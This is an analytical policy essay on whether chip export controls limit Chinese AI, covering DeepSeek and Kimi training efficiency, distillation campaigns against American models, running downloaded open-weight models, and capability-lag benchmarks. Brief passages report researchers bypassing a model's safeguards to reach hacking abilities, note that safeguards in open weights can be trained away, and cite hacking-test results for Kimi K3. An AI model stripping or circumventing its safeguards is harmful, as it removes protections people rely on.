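DeepSeek-V3's biggest saving in compute came from its sparse mixture-of-experts design. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Using all of them would take about 18 times as much arithmetic, but the actual saving is smaller because a conventional model of the same quality would need fewer parameters.

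Sparse models are harder to train because the network learns which experts should handle each token, and it tends to favor a few. The chips that hold those experts then fall behind while the others wait. The usual fix is to penalize uneven use during training, which can make the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds a number to each expert's score, lowering that number when the expert gets too many tokens and raising it when the expert gets too few.

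Attention, the step in which a model looks back at earlier text, also takes a lot of compute and memory. V3 stores a compressed version of each token's entry in the KV cache and expands it when needed. This mainly saves memory while the model generates text, so it helps with RL and serving users more than with pretraining.

DeepSeek also did most of the arithmetic in 8 bits instead of 16, because chips can do 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast. An 8-bit number can take only 256 values, so when numbers share a scale, one unusually large number can make the others round badly. DeepSeek scaled the numbers in small groups so that an outlier affected only its own group. It also found that the H800 kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up 8-bit products, which caused errors of nearly 2 percent in one test. Its software therefore moved the running totals to more precise registers after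 every 128 additions. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25 percent of the 16-bit result.

The export limits don't discourage training with 8-bit numbers, because total processing performance (TPP) counts an 8-bit operation as half of a 16-bit one. A developer who switches from 16 bits to 8 can get up to twice as many operations from a chip with the same TPP.

The last set of savings came from working around slow links. In V3, sending tokens to experts on other servers took about as long as the computing. DeepSeek's DualPipe software passes two batches through the network in opposite directions, so a chip can compute on one while exchanging data for the other. Without any overlap, each step would take about twice as long. DeepSeek also limited each token to experts on at most four servers. Each token is sent to a server only once, over a network that runs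 at 50 gigabytes per second, and the chips inside pass it on over links that run at 160 gigabytes per second. Managing this traffic took up 20 of each chip's 132 cores.

### What the $5.6 million leaves out

DeepSeek priced the training run at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour:

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
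| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

The rule of thumb for pretraining supports the chip-hours. V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

At their 16-bit peak, the chips could have done about 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the reported hours, so their utilization was about 34 percent, or about 17 percent measured against the 8-bit peak. Both figures are plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard formulas to predict 2.5 million chip-hours and concluded that V3 does not depart from known scaling laws. Those formulas predict chip-hours, not model quality, so they can't show whether DeepSeek got an unusually good model for its compute.

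The $5.6 million covers only the final training run and, according to DeepSeek, excludes earlier research and experiments on architecture, algorithms and data. If that run took 12 to 23 percent of the compute budget, as Denain and Wu found at Z.ai and MiniMax, the whole program would have cost $25 million to $45 million before salaries. The post-training figure is small partly because V3 learned some of its reasoning from a model in DeepSeek's R1 series, and the table apparently leaves out that model's training.

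### What DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 added

V4-Flash, from DeepSeek's next generation of models, took about a quarter less pretraining compute than V3, and DeepSeek reports that its base model beat that of the later V3.2 on most internal benchmarks. V4-Pro took about three times as much compute as V3, so DeepSeek used its efficiency gains there to build a stronger model rather than to reduce compute.

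V4's attention merges the cache entries of neighboring tokens. In some layers, the model then reads only the few merged entries that matter most. In others, it merges many more tokens and reads all of the results. A short stretch of recent text stays uncompressed. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that with a million tokens of context, V4-Pro does 27 percent as much arithmetic per token as V3.2. Long-running agents therefore benefit far more than chatbots answering short questions.

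Moonshot AI's K3 is even larger, with 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for each token (*Kimi K3*, 2026). If Moonshot trained it on 30 trillion tokens, the same number as the illustrative model, pretraining took about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly six times as much as V3.

In 69 of K3's 93 layers, a fixed-size summary replaces the growing cache, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). The other 24 layers, about a quarter, can still look up any earlier token, and that share is typical of the seven 2026 models the paper compares. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* reports that Moonshot used the compute it saved on attention and communication to run agentic RL in 51 million sandboxes.

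Both companies cut precision further by post-training their models to tolerate weights stored in 4 bits. DeepSeek notes that current chips multiply 4-bit numbers by 8-bit ones no faster than they multiply two 8-bit numbers, so for now the gain is in memory.

DeepSeek also improved its communication software. V4's software divides the experts into waves, so a chip can start work on one wave while the tokens for the next are still arriving. This made ordinary inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast, and RL rollouts and fast agent services up to 1.96 times as fast. DeepSeek tested it on Huawei's Ascend chips as well as Nvidia's, so some of the speedup can carry over to Chinese hardware.

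K3 depends on fast links more than V3 did. Kimi (2026) recommends running K3 on systems that connect at least 64 chips at high speed. Nvidia's Blackwell racks and Huawei's CloudMatrix both meet that condition. Developers can work around slow links, as V3 shows, but K3 suggests that they design for better hardware when they have access to it.

Moonshot remained short of chips despite its efficiency. It had to pause new subscriptions after K3's launch because it lacked compute, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (2026) notes that Moonshot also did not price K3 as a cheap substitute for American models.

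### How fast the compute requirement falls

Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability. If that compute falls threefold a year, a model that takes 4,000 H100s to train this year would take about 1,300 next year. The name is slightly misleading, because Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that most of the gain might come from better training data rather than new algorithms.

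Estimates of how fast algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to reach a given capability range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. The best-known estimate, published by Ho and colleagues in 2024, is about threefold, but it covers only pretraining and uses data from 2012 to 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates about sixfold, with a range of 1 (no progress) to 50. A check in the same paper, based on later models that matched earlier ones with less compute, gave rates from 2 to 400, with a median of about 10, but the paper calls this method quite unreliable.

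*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a US nonprofit that warns about AI risk, estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability fell 16-fold to 60-fold per year from 2023 to 2025. It fits a trend to the models that reached each level with the least compute, and it includes gains from post-training. The estimate applies to developers catching up to a level that others have already reached. These developers know that the level is achievable and can use published methods or learn from a stronger model's outputs.

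Commenters on the post thought the estimate was too high because newer models are more likely to be tuned to the benchmarks, and because many have had reasoning training, which may reduce the compute needed for training by using more at inference. The author replied that reasoning training is itself a form of algorithmic progress. That's reasonable, but a state with few chips gains less from a model that takes little compute to train if it takes a lot to run.

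The choice of estimate matters for the November 2026 rule on rented chips, with its limit of 757 H100s. The table shows how soon a run as good as the illustrative one, which needs 4,000, would fit under that limit:

| Algorithmic progress per year | H100s needed after one year | Time until 757 are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1,333 | 18 months |
| 6× | 667 | 11 months |
| 16× | 250 | 7 months |
| 60× | 67 | 5 months |

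As a rough comparison, Moonshot says that K3 improved "scaling efficiency" by about 2.5 times over Kimi K2, which came out a year earlier. That is close to the threefold estimate, but the company is describing its own work. A follower can probably do better than threefold by copying, though a steady sixtyfold is hard to believe because that estimate is so sensitive to tuning for benchmarks. Even at the slowest rate in the table, a fixed limit on chips stops blocking a given level of ability within two years.

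### Why efficiency alone does not close the gap

Pilz, Heim and Brown separate two effects of more efficient training methods in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). The access effect is that more developers can afford a given level of performance. The performance effect is that every developer who can use the methods gets more performance from the same investment, including those already in the lead. In the paper's example, the largest investor reaches a dangerous capability first and has moved well beyond it by the time a smaller investor reaches it.

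A simple calculation shows both effects. Suppose a leader has 40,000 H100s and a follower has 4,000. Neither buys more, and both get methods that are three times as efficient every year. The table gives each side's compute as the number of H100s that would do the same job with the original methods:

| Year | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40,000 | 4,000 |
| 1 | 120,000 | 12,000 |
| 2 | 360,000 | 36,000 |
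| 3 | 1,080,000 | 108,000 |

Soon after the second year, the follower has more effective compute than the leader had at the start. This is the access effect. But the leader still has ten times as much as the follower, because the performance effect has raised both by the same factor.

Shared progress does shorten the lag in time. The lag formula in the first section counted only the growth in compute, which is fourfold a year. With threefold algorithmic progress on top, effective compute grows 12-fold a year, and a tenfold shortage produces a lag of:

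12 months × log(10) / log(12) ≈ 11 months

The formula gave a lag of 20 months without algorithmic progress, and with sixfold progress the lag would be about 9 months. The gap is tenfold in both cases, but both sides advance faster in the second, so the follower reaches the leader's earlier level sooner. A safety plan that relies on time to prepare therefore has less time as algorithms improve, even if the gap does not narrow.

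The example assumes that methods spread equally well in both directions. Some methods clearly spread. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model that has an attention design similar to V3's and was trained with Muon, a method of updating weights that Keller Jordan and colleagues published in 2024. DeepSeek then used Muon for V4, citing Moonshot's work on it. But leading American companies keep many of their methods secret, while DeepSeek and Moonshot publish theirs. If the leader could use the follower's ideas at once and the follower got the leader's ideas six months late, the effective gap would grow from 10-fold to about 17-fold and the lag to about 14 months.

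Workarounds for weak chips are an exception, because a developer with better chips has less use for them. They can narrow the gap, but only by recovering performance that the weak chips had lost. DeepSeek's communication software lets an H800 get closer to its peak speed, but it can't make up for having 2,048 chips instead of 20,000.

### Did the controls cause the savings?

Critics of the controls often argue that the chip shortage forced Chinese engineers to become more efficient. Gradient Flow's *Why AI Efficiency Outruns Hardware Shortages* quotes Tencent's president telling investors that the company had "ample high-end chips" for several more rounds of training because its software gets more out of smaller clusters. Tencent had a reason to reassure its investors. Gradient Flow also reports that Chinese firms have matched earlier results with clusters a fifth of the size, but it names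 no firm and gives no measurements. The Internet Governance Project cites DeepSeek's model designs as one way China offsets the controls.

DeepSeek's software for slow links is weaker evidence for this explanation than it seems, because the tightest bottleneck DeepSeek describes is the network between servers. The controls slowed the links inside each server, which were still more than three times as fast as that network. An H100 cluster with the same network equipment would face a similar bottleneck, so its owner would also want such software.

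Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, looked for a broader response in research papers. They found that after the October 2022 controls, Chinese work on compression, fine-tuning that takes less compute, faster inference and AI on small devices grew relative to American work. But their measure is the number of Chinese contributions minus the number of American ones, so it rises whenever China publishes more AI papers of every kind, and they report that China's total output did grow sharply relative to America's. Their data start in 2022, so they have only three quarters from before the controls to show whether the trend had already begun. ChatGPT also came out the month after the controls and changed what researchers worked on everywhere.

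Jin and colleagues' second test uses forks, which are copies that programmers make of public code on GitHub. Around four US policy changes, weekly forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project in the group they associate with China and by 0.012 in the American group. The increase was largest around the chip controls. However, they infer a programmer's country from the time of day, counting forks made up to hour 17 as Chinese and later ones as American. If the clock is set to universal time, as is usual for such data, the Chinese group includes most of the European working day and part of the American morning. More copying of open models also doesn't show that programmers invented ways to train them with less compute. Jin and colleagues claim only an association.

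The history of these methods suggests that chip scarcity was not their main cause. Google researchers were training sparse mixture-of-experts models before the controls, and the V3 report cites work on low-precision training from 2017 and 2019. It also notes that Nvidia had announced that its Blackwell chips would support small-group scaling, the technique DeepSeek used for its 8-bit arithmetic. The threefold estimate of algorithmic progress is based mostly on models from before the controls.

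Scarcity still probably affected which problems Chinese engineers chose. DeepSeek had more reason than an American company to use the H800 as fully as possible and to make its software run on Ascend chips. But any developer with a limited budget benefits from saving compute, and when DeepSeek and Moonshot apparently gained access to Blackwells, they trained larger models. A better test of scarcity's effect would compare how much compute American and Chinese developers used to reach the same level of ability at the same time, but the leading American companies do not publish those figures for their closed models.

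## Distillation and open-weight models

Premise 3 is that a state without advanced chips can't get the capability another way. More efficient training weakens that premise only slowly, because somebody still has to pay for a large pretraining run. But a state can reuse a run that somebody else has paid for, by training its own model on a stronger model's answers (distillation) or by downloading the stronger model.

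### What distillation transfers

To distill a model, a developer has a stronger model (the teacher) answer a set of tasks and trains a weaker model (the student) to produce the same answers. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. DeepSeek did something similar when it merged the specialist models behind V4, and its student could copy the specialists' probabilities for each next token, whereas an outsider usually sees only the teacher's text.

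The text is valuable because somebody else's chips produced it. In the earlier rough calculation, generating attempts took about 70 percent of the chip time in RL. A student that copies a teacher's successful attempts skips much of that work, and training on the copies is cheap. The largest campaign described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) collected 151 million exchanges with Claude, each a request and a reply. If an exchange averages 5,000 tokens, training the illustrative model on all of them once would take:

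6 × (50 × 10⁹) × (151 × 10⁶ × 5,000) ≈ 2.3 × 10²³ FLOP

That is 2.5 percent of the illustrative pretraining run, or about two days on its 4,000 H100s.

This estimate implies that extracting capabilities at scale doesn't take many advanced chips, which weakens an argument in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The company, which supports export controls, says distillation strengthens the case for them because extraction at scale also requires these chips. The argument is stronger when applied to the student model, which must already be good to make use of the answers, because pretraining a good model does take thousands of chips.

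Chinese researchers have published their own distillation work. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published in The Straits Times, reports the results of a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company records and government documents. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 bilingual examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. In a February 2026 paper, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and Meituan used GPT-4o's plans for dividing programming work among several agents to train a smaller model to organize such work.

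These examples suggest that distillation is best at passing on ways of working, such as how to break up a problem or when to use a tool. Anthropic reports large gains in agentic tasks, coding and reasoning from its own experiments, which used fewer exchanges than the Chinese campaigns collected. It also found that a student model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the exchanges barely mention those subjects, because better general reasoning helps there too. Anthropic gives no measurements, and it has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

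Factual knowledge probably transfers less well. The pretrained V4-Pro knew far more facts than the smaller V4-Flash, and a few million examples are a poor substitute for what a larger network learns in pretraining. According to Anthropic, safeguards don't transfer. A developer collecting a teacher's best code has little reason to collect its refusals, so how careful a distilled agent is depends on its new developer. The Shanghai researchers warned that heavy reliance on distillation leaves a developer dependent on other people's breakthroughs. But a student can keep improving through its own RL, so it isn't strictly limited to the teacher's level.

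### The accusations against Chinese developers

American companies and officials made a series of accusations in 2026, and the numbers grew quickly:

| Date | Accuser | Accused | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | MiniMax, Moonshot AI, DeepSeek | Over 13 million, 3.4 million and 150,000 exchanges, through about 24,000 accounts |
| April | White House | "Foreign entities, principally based in China" | "Industrial-scale campaigns", with tens of thousands of accounts |
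| June | Anthropic | Alibaba | 28.8 million exchanges from 22 April to 5 June |
| 8 September | NSA, FBI and CISA | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun, Zhipu | Distillation is "the core, not merely a supplement" of their development |
| September | Anthropic | Alibaba | 151 million exchanges from May to July |
| 30 September | OpenAI | People linked to Moonshot AI | Related activity across more than 15,000 users |

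The April wording comes from a White House memo by Michael Kratsios, which ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* and PC Gamer quote. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* gives Anthropic's June figures, and IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* gives OpenAI's.

The September advisory from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency dates DeepSeek's campaigns to late 2024, around the time V3 came out. It says the widely cited $5.6 million training cost leaves out the price of data obtained by distillation. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* notes that the agencies were careful about Beijing's role, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much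 weaker claim than that the government ordered them.

China's embassy in Washington called the April accusation "pure slander", and a spokesman dismissed the September advisory as an attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's request for comment, although Moonshot had earlier denied developing its models through distillation. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who accuses Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" by objecting to a technique the whole industry uses. When US officials raised the issue at a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators defended distillation as standard practice. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but promised nothing specific.

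Outsiders can check very little of this. According to IBTimes UK, nobody has independently published server logs, account records or training data. The Reuters review shows that Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models, but the papers it describes use older teacher models and mostly small data sets. They don't confirm a covert campaign of 151 million exchanges.

It is even harder to say how much of Chinese models' progress distillation explains. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed and called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the agencies nor Anthropic measured distillation's role in China's wider AI industry.

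The number of exchanges is a bad guide to how strong a developer is. In Anthropic's February figures, MiniMax had almost 90 times as many exchanges with its models as DeepSeek did, but few people would call MiniMax the stronger developer. DeepSeek may have taken more from other companies' models, used its exchanges better, or not needed them much.

The leading companies' defenses against distillation may provide a better test of the American explanation. Kratsios argued in April that capabilities built on distillation may not last as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new safeguards cut the data that distillers collected by 90 to 99 percent. But The Information reported in October, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek and Moonshot had turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra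 instead, a claim that IBTimes UK describes as unverified. If every leading company blocked distillation and Chinese models then fell further behind, the American explanation would look much stronger.

### What it takes to run a downloaded model

Distillation still requires a developer with a good model and the staff to train it. An open-weight model requires much less, because the finished weights are a file. One of the largest is Moonshot's Kimi K3. At 4 bits, or half a byte, each, its 2.8 trillion weights take up:

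2.8 × 10¹² × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes

That fits on one large hard drive. To run the model at a useful speed, an operator has to hold the weights in the fast memory beside the processors. The number of chips therefore depends on how much memory each has:

| Chip | Memory | Chips needed to hold K3's weights |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 18 |
| H20 | 96 GB | 15 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 128 GB | 11 |
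| H200 | 141 GB | 10 |

These are minimums, because the agents' caches also need memory. The 64 chips that Moonshot recommends would cost $1.6 million at the $25,000 per H200 assumed earlier, before servers and networking. Scaled down from Sastry and colleagues' figure, the power draw of 64 H100s would be about 80 kilowatts, which makes such a cluster practically impossible to spot from above.

K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token, about twice as many as the illustrative model, so an H100 could serve about five K3 agents by the earlier rough estimate. The 64 chips would support about 300 agents. A single slow agent needs no AI chips. An ordinary server with enough memory can read about 500 gigabytes per second, and K3 needs about 52 gigabytes of weights per token, so the server could produce perhaps nine or ten tokens per second.

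Public evidence about the AI chips in Russia, Iran and North Korea is thin, so the best guide to what they could get is what other buyers have obtained. C4ADS traced 56 restricted chips to Chinese universities and research institutions, almost enough for one 64-chip cluster. The broker who handled 4,800 chips could have supplied 75 such clusters. A foreign data center can rent out 757 H100s without a license, enough for 11 clusters, although broader US sanctions forbid most American dealings with Iran and North Korea.

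Russia and Iran therefore look easily able to get 64 chips. North Korea probably could too, since it is poorer and more isolated but would need only one successful shipment. Running K3 at the scale of the 30,000 agents on Anthropic's internal platform would be much harder, because it would take about 6,000 H100s, and a smuggling network would have to deliver them undetected.

### Turning the weights into an agent

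K3 needs little adapting, because Moonshot already trained it on agent tasks. The operator mainly has to connect it to software tools and give it a goal. A state that wants a more specialized model can train K3 further. Scaling up the earlier 288-chip-hour RL run, which trained a model with 8 billion parameters, to K3's size gives about 3,700 chip-hours, or two and a half days on 64 chips. This estimate omits failed experiments and the extra memory that training needs, but even ten times as much would take the same chips only about 24 days. Jin and colleagues found that the best versions fine-tuned by outsiders repeatedly matched or beat the official releases on standard benchmarks, with the largest gains in small models.

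Tests of K3's hacking skills suggest what such a state would get. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) summarizes results that the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a week after the model's release. K3 broke all the way through a simulated corporate network in one of ten attempts, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times in ten. In a test of 41 recent flaws in a browser engine, K3 never gained full control, while the best closed models did so on about 20. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would get less from them. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, and anyone who holds the weights can train away whatever safeguards they contain.

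### Why developers short of chips give models away

Chinese companies publish many of the leading open-weight models, and their shortage of chips may be part of the reason. A company that can't serve every customer, as Moonshot couldn't after K3's launch, loses less by letting others run its model on their own hardware, and it still gains users and a reputation.

Government policy also favors openness. Jin and colleagues trace Chinese support for open collaboration back to a 2015 strategy, well before the chip controls. A 2025 policy called for "a thriving open-source ecosystem", and Alibaba had already released more than 100 open-weight models from its Qwen 2.5 family the year before. Jin and colleagues argue that openness became more valuable under the controls, because a country that can run and modify a model itself depends less on foreign suppliers. The controls may therefore have encouraged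 a trend that had already begun.

### Controlling models instead of chips

The United States has also tried to control models. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced, would have covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, about 11 times the compute of the illustrative run and five times the estimate for K3. The rule exempted open-weight models.

On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign person anywhere in the world could use its two most capable models, Mythos and Fable. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company couldn't separate foreign from American users at short notice, so it shut the models off for everyone.

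Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains why lawyers found the order strange. BIS had previously treated only weights and code as controlled technology, not models, and the order contradicted the agency's earlier advice on remote access. The letter relied partly on a rule against helping foreign military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but also applied it to Canadians and Germans. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told Congress that no other department had reviewed the order and that none had to, according to S&P Global (2026).

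The government has not fully explained its reasons. It acted after a US company warned officials that researchers had bypassed the models' safeguards and accessed their hacking abilities. Anthropic called the episode a narrow misunderstanding and said other available models could do the same things. According to Tech Policy Press, one single-source report said officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might distill it.

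On 26 June Lutnick exempted selected American organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June he withdrew the whole order, which had lasted 18 days. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that he cited a new BIS assessment of the risk that the models would end up in the wrong hands. Woodward and Rogoyski write that Fable became available abroad again on 1 July with tighter safeguards.

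Limiting who can use a model seems to hinder distillation. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distill Mythos 5, which the general public can't use, while distillers have repeatedly targeted its public models. That is a reason to restrict the most dangerous models, and a company can do so without an export order. But blocking all foreigners pushes allies toward suppliers that Washington can't cut off. CEPA argues that the episode made Chinese open-weight models more attractive to European and Asian customers. Moonshot released K3 about two weeks after the order ended.

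US officials also considered restricting Americans' use of Chinese open-weight models, according to reports that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others replied in July with a joint statement defending open weights, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Such a restriction would not remove copies of the models from servers in other countries, such as Iran, whatever its effect on American security.

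### What is left of premise 3

Premise 3 fails for any capability found in a model whose weights have been published. A state that could never pretrain K3 can run it on a few dozen chips, and export controls that let hundreds of thousands of chips through can't reliably stop a few dozen. The premise holds up better for the newest closed models, which a state without chips can neither train nor download. It also holds for running very large numbers of agents, because a state that has the weights still needs enough chips to run them.

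Chip controls can still affect states like Iran indirectly, by limiting which open-weight models they can download. Some of the leading Chinese open-weight models show signs of having been trained on restricted Blackwell chips, so cutting Chinese developers off from those chips could slow the supply of strong models to everyone else, including careless governments. The slowdown would be smaller if Western companies published comparable models instead, and several of them are lobbying to keep open weights legal.

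Woodward and Rogoyski cite analysts who think China might restrict its companies' future open-weight models, for example if someone used one to attack Chinese interests. Other states would then have to wait for newer models, but they would keep the ones they had already downloaded.

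## How far behind Chinese AI is, and how much of the gap the controls explain

Smuggled and rented chips, cheaper training and distillation have kept Chinese developers close to American ones, but Chinese developers have not caught up. How far behind they are depends on whether one counts chips or compares models.

### The compute gap

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates, as of October 2026, that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The estimate is based on customs records and figures for domestic production.

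Customs records show where a server landed but not who uses it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) warns that counts of large AI clusters by country have the same problem, because customers can use many of them remotely. The Blackwells that ByteDance reportedly rents in Malaysia would count as Malaysian. The Chinese total may already include some smuggled servers. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, and Epoch AI considers the mismatch consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling. The Chinese total would still omit any server that nobody declared at either border.

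ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up every route, including rental:

| Route | H100e |
|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 |
| Rental abroad | 1,026,000 |
| Total | About 2.8 million |

The article gives a range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. A companion article, which started from the compute that Chinese developers need to train and serve their models, also gives about 2.8 million. The two writers compared their estimates only after both had finished.

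Rental is the largest item and the least certain, because the estimate comes from a simulation that includes a multiplier for undiscovered deals. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use the rented chips for large training runs, because of network delays. Those delays are a weak reason for doubt, since only the training data and the finished weights have to cross the border.

If the ChinaTalk total is right, China can use about 14 percent of the world's roughly 20 million H100e, and the American advantage falls to about 5 to 1. The advantage is larger when compute is counted by ownership. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Five American cloud companies owned 71 percent, about 14 times as much.

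These counts use peak arithmetic speed, which is a poor measure of how many agents a country can run. China's 1.5 million H20s count as only 224,000 H100e, although an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at running models, according to ChinaTalk. But the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its compute grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Presumably much of that gain came from new chips that BIS does not let China buy.

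### Months behind on tests

A capability lag is the time between one country's best model reaching a score and another country's best model matching it. Epoch AI measures it with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing office, ran its own tests of DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which CAISI (2026) describes. Britain's AI Security Institute tested V4-Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on hacking for AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

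| Measure | Models tested | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index, since 2023 | Best Chinese models | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI's index, since January 2026 | Best open-weight models, mostly Chinese | 4 on average |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| | V4-Pro | 5 |
| AISI, attack on a simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Nearly 7 |
| | V4-Pro | More than 7 |
| CAISI, tests in five fields | V4-Pro | 8 |
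| DeepSeek's own choice of tests | V4-Pro | 2 |

The seven-month average covers models up to December 2025, so it leaves out Kimi K3. The four-month figure for open-weight models depends on how one reads the index. Epoch AI also gives that gap as 8 points, and it reports that the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points is nearly seven months.

CAISI's method comes from school testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that

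chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

CAISI fits its scale to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. V4-Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which means GPT-5.5 had more than ten times the odds of solving a given task. The American model with the score closest to V4-Pro's was GPT-5, which is about eight months older.

The average hides a pattern that matters for agents. These are some of CAISI's scores, in percent:

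| Test | V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| Repairing software, public test (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| Rewriting software, private test (PortBench) | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32 | 46 | 71 |

V4-Pro nearly kept up on exam questions but fell far behind on two of the three tests that require an agent to work through many steps. AISI also found a longer lag on a 32-step network attack than on short tasks. It treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests, and because a model that stalls might lack either hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, also did worse on agentic hacking and software tasks than Claude Opus 4,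 an American model about half a year older.

Kimi K3 narrowed the gap with the best American models but did not close it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of the network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. The simulated network had no defenders, so these figures don't predict success against a well-run company.

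### Why the measurements disagree

DeepSeek's tests put V4-Pro two months behind and CAISI's put it eight months behind because the two organizations used different benchmarks. DeepSeek picked the benchmarks in its report, while CAISI committed to its list before seeing any results and included tests that no developer could have trained on. DeepSeek did not need to inflate its scores to get the smaller gap, and when CAISI reran one of the company's benchmarks, it reproduced the score.

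SPAR, a small research project, compared 194 pairs of scores and found that companies' own figures are on average 5 percentage points higher than independent ones, with no significant difference between American and Chinese companies. It also found that the measured gap between the two countries varies nearly fivefold depending on the metric.

Percentages are the least useful measure of the gap. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May and 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3 percent. A percentage gap depends on how hard the test is. V4-Pro, for example, was 3 points behind GPT-5.5 in competition mathematics and 34 points behind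 on PortBench. On Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, the leading American model scored 1,503 in March 2026 and the leading Chinese model 1,464. Stanford's AI Index reports this gap as 2.7 percent, but Arena's scale has no natural zero, so adding 1,000 points to every model's score would shrink that percentage without changing anything else. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point lead means the American model would win about 56 of every 100 votes against the Chinese model.

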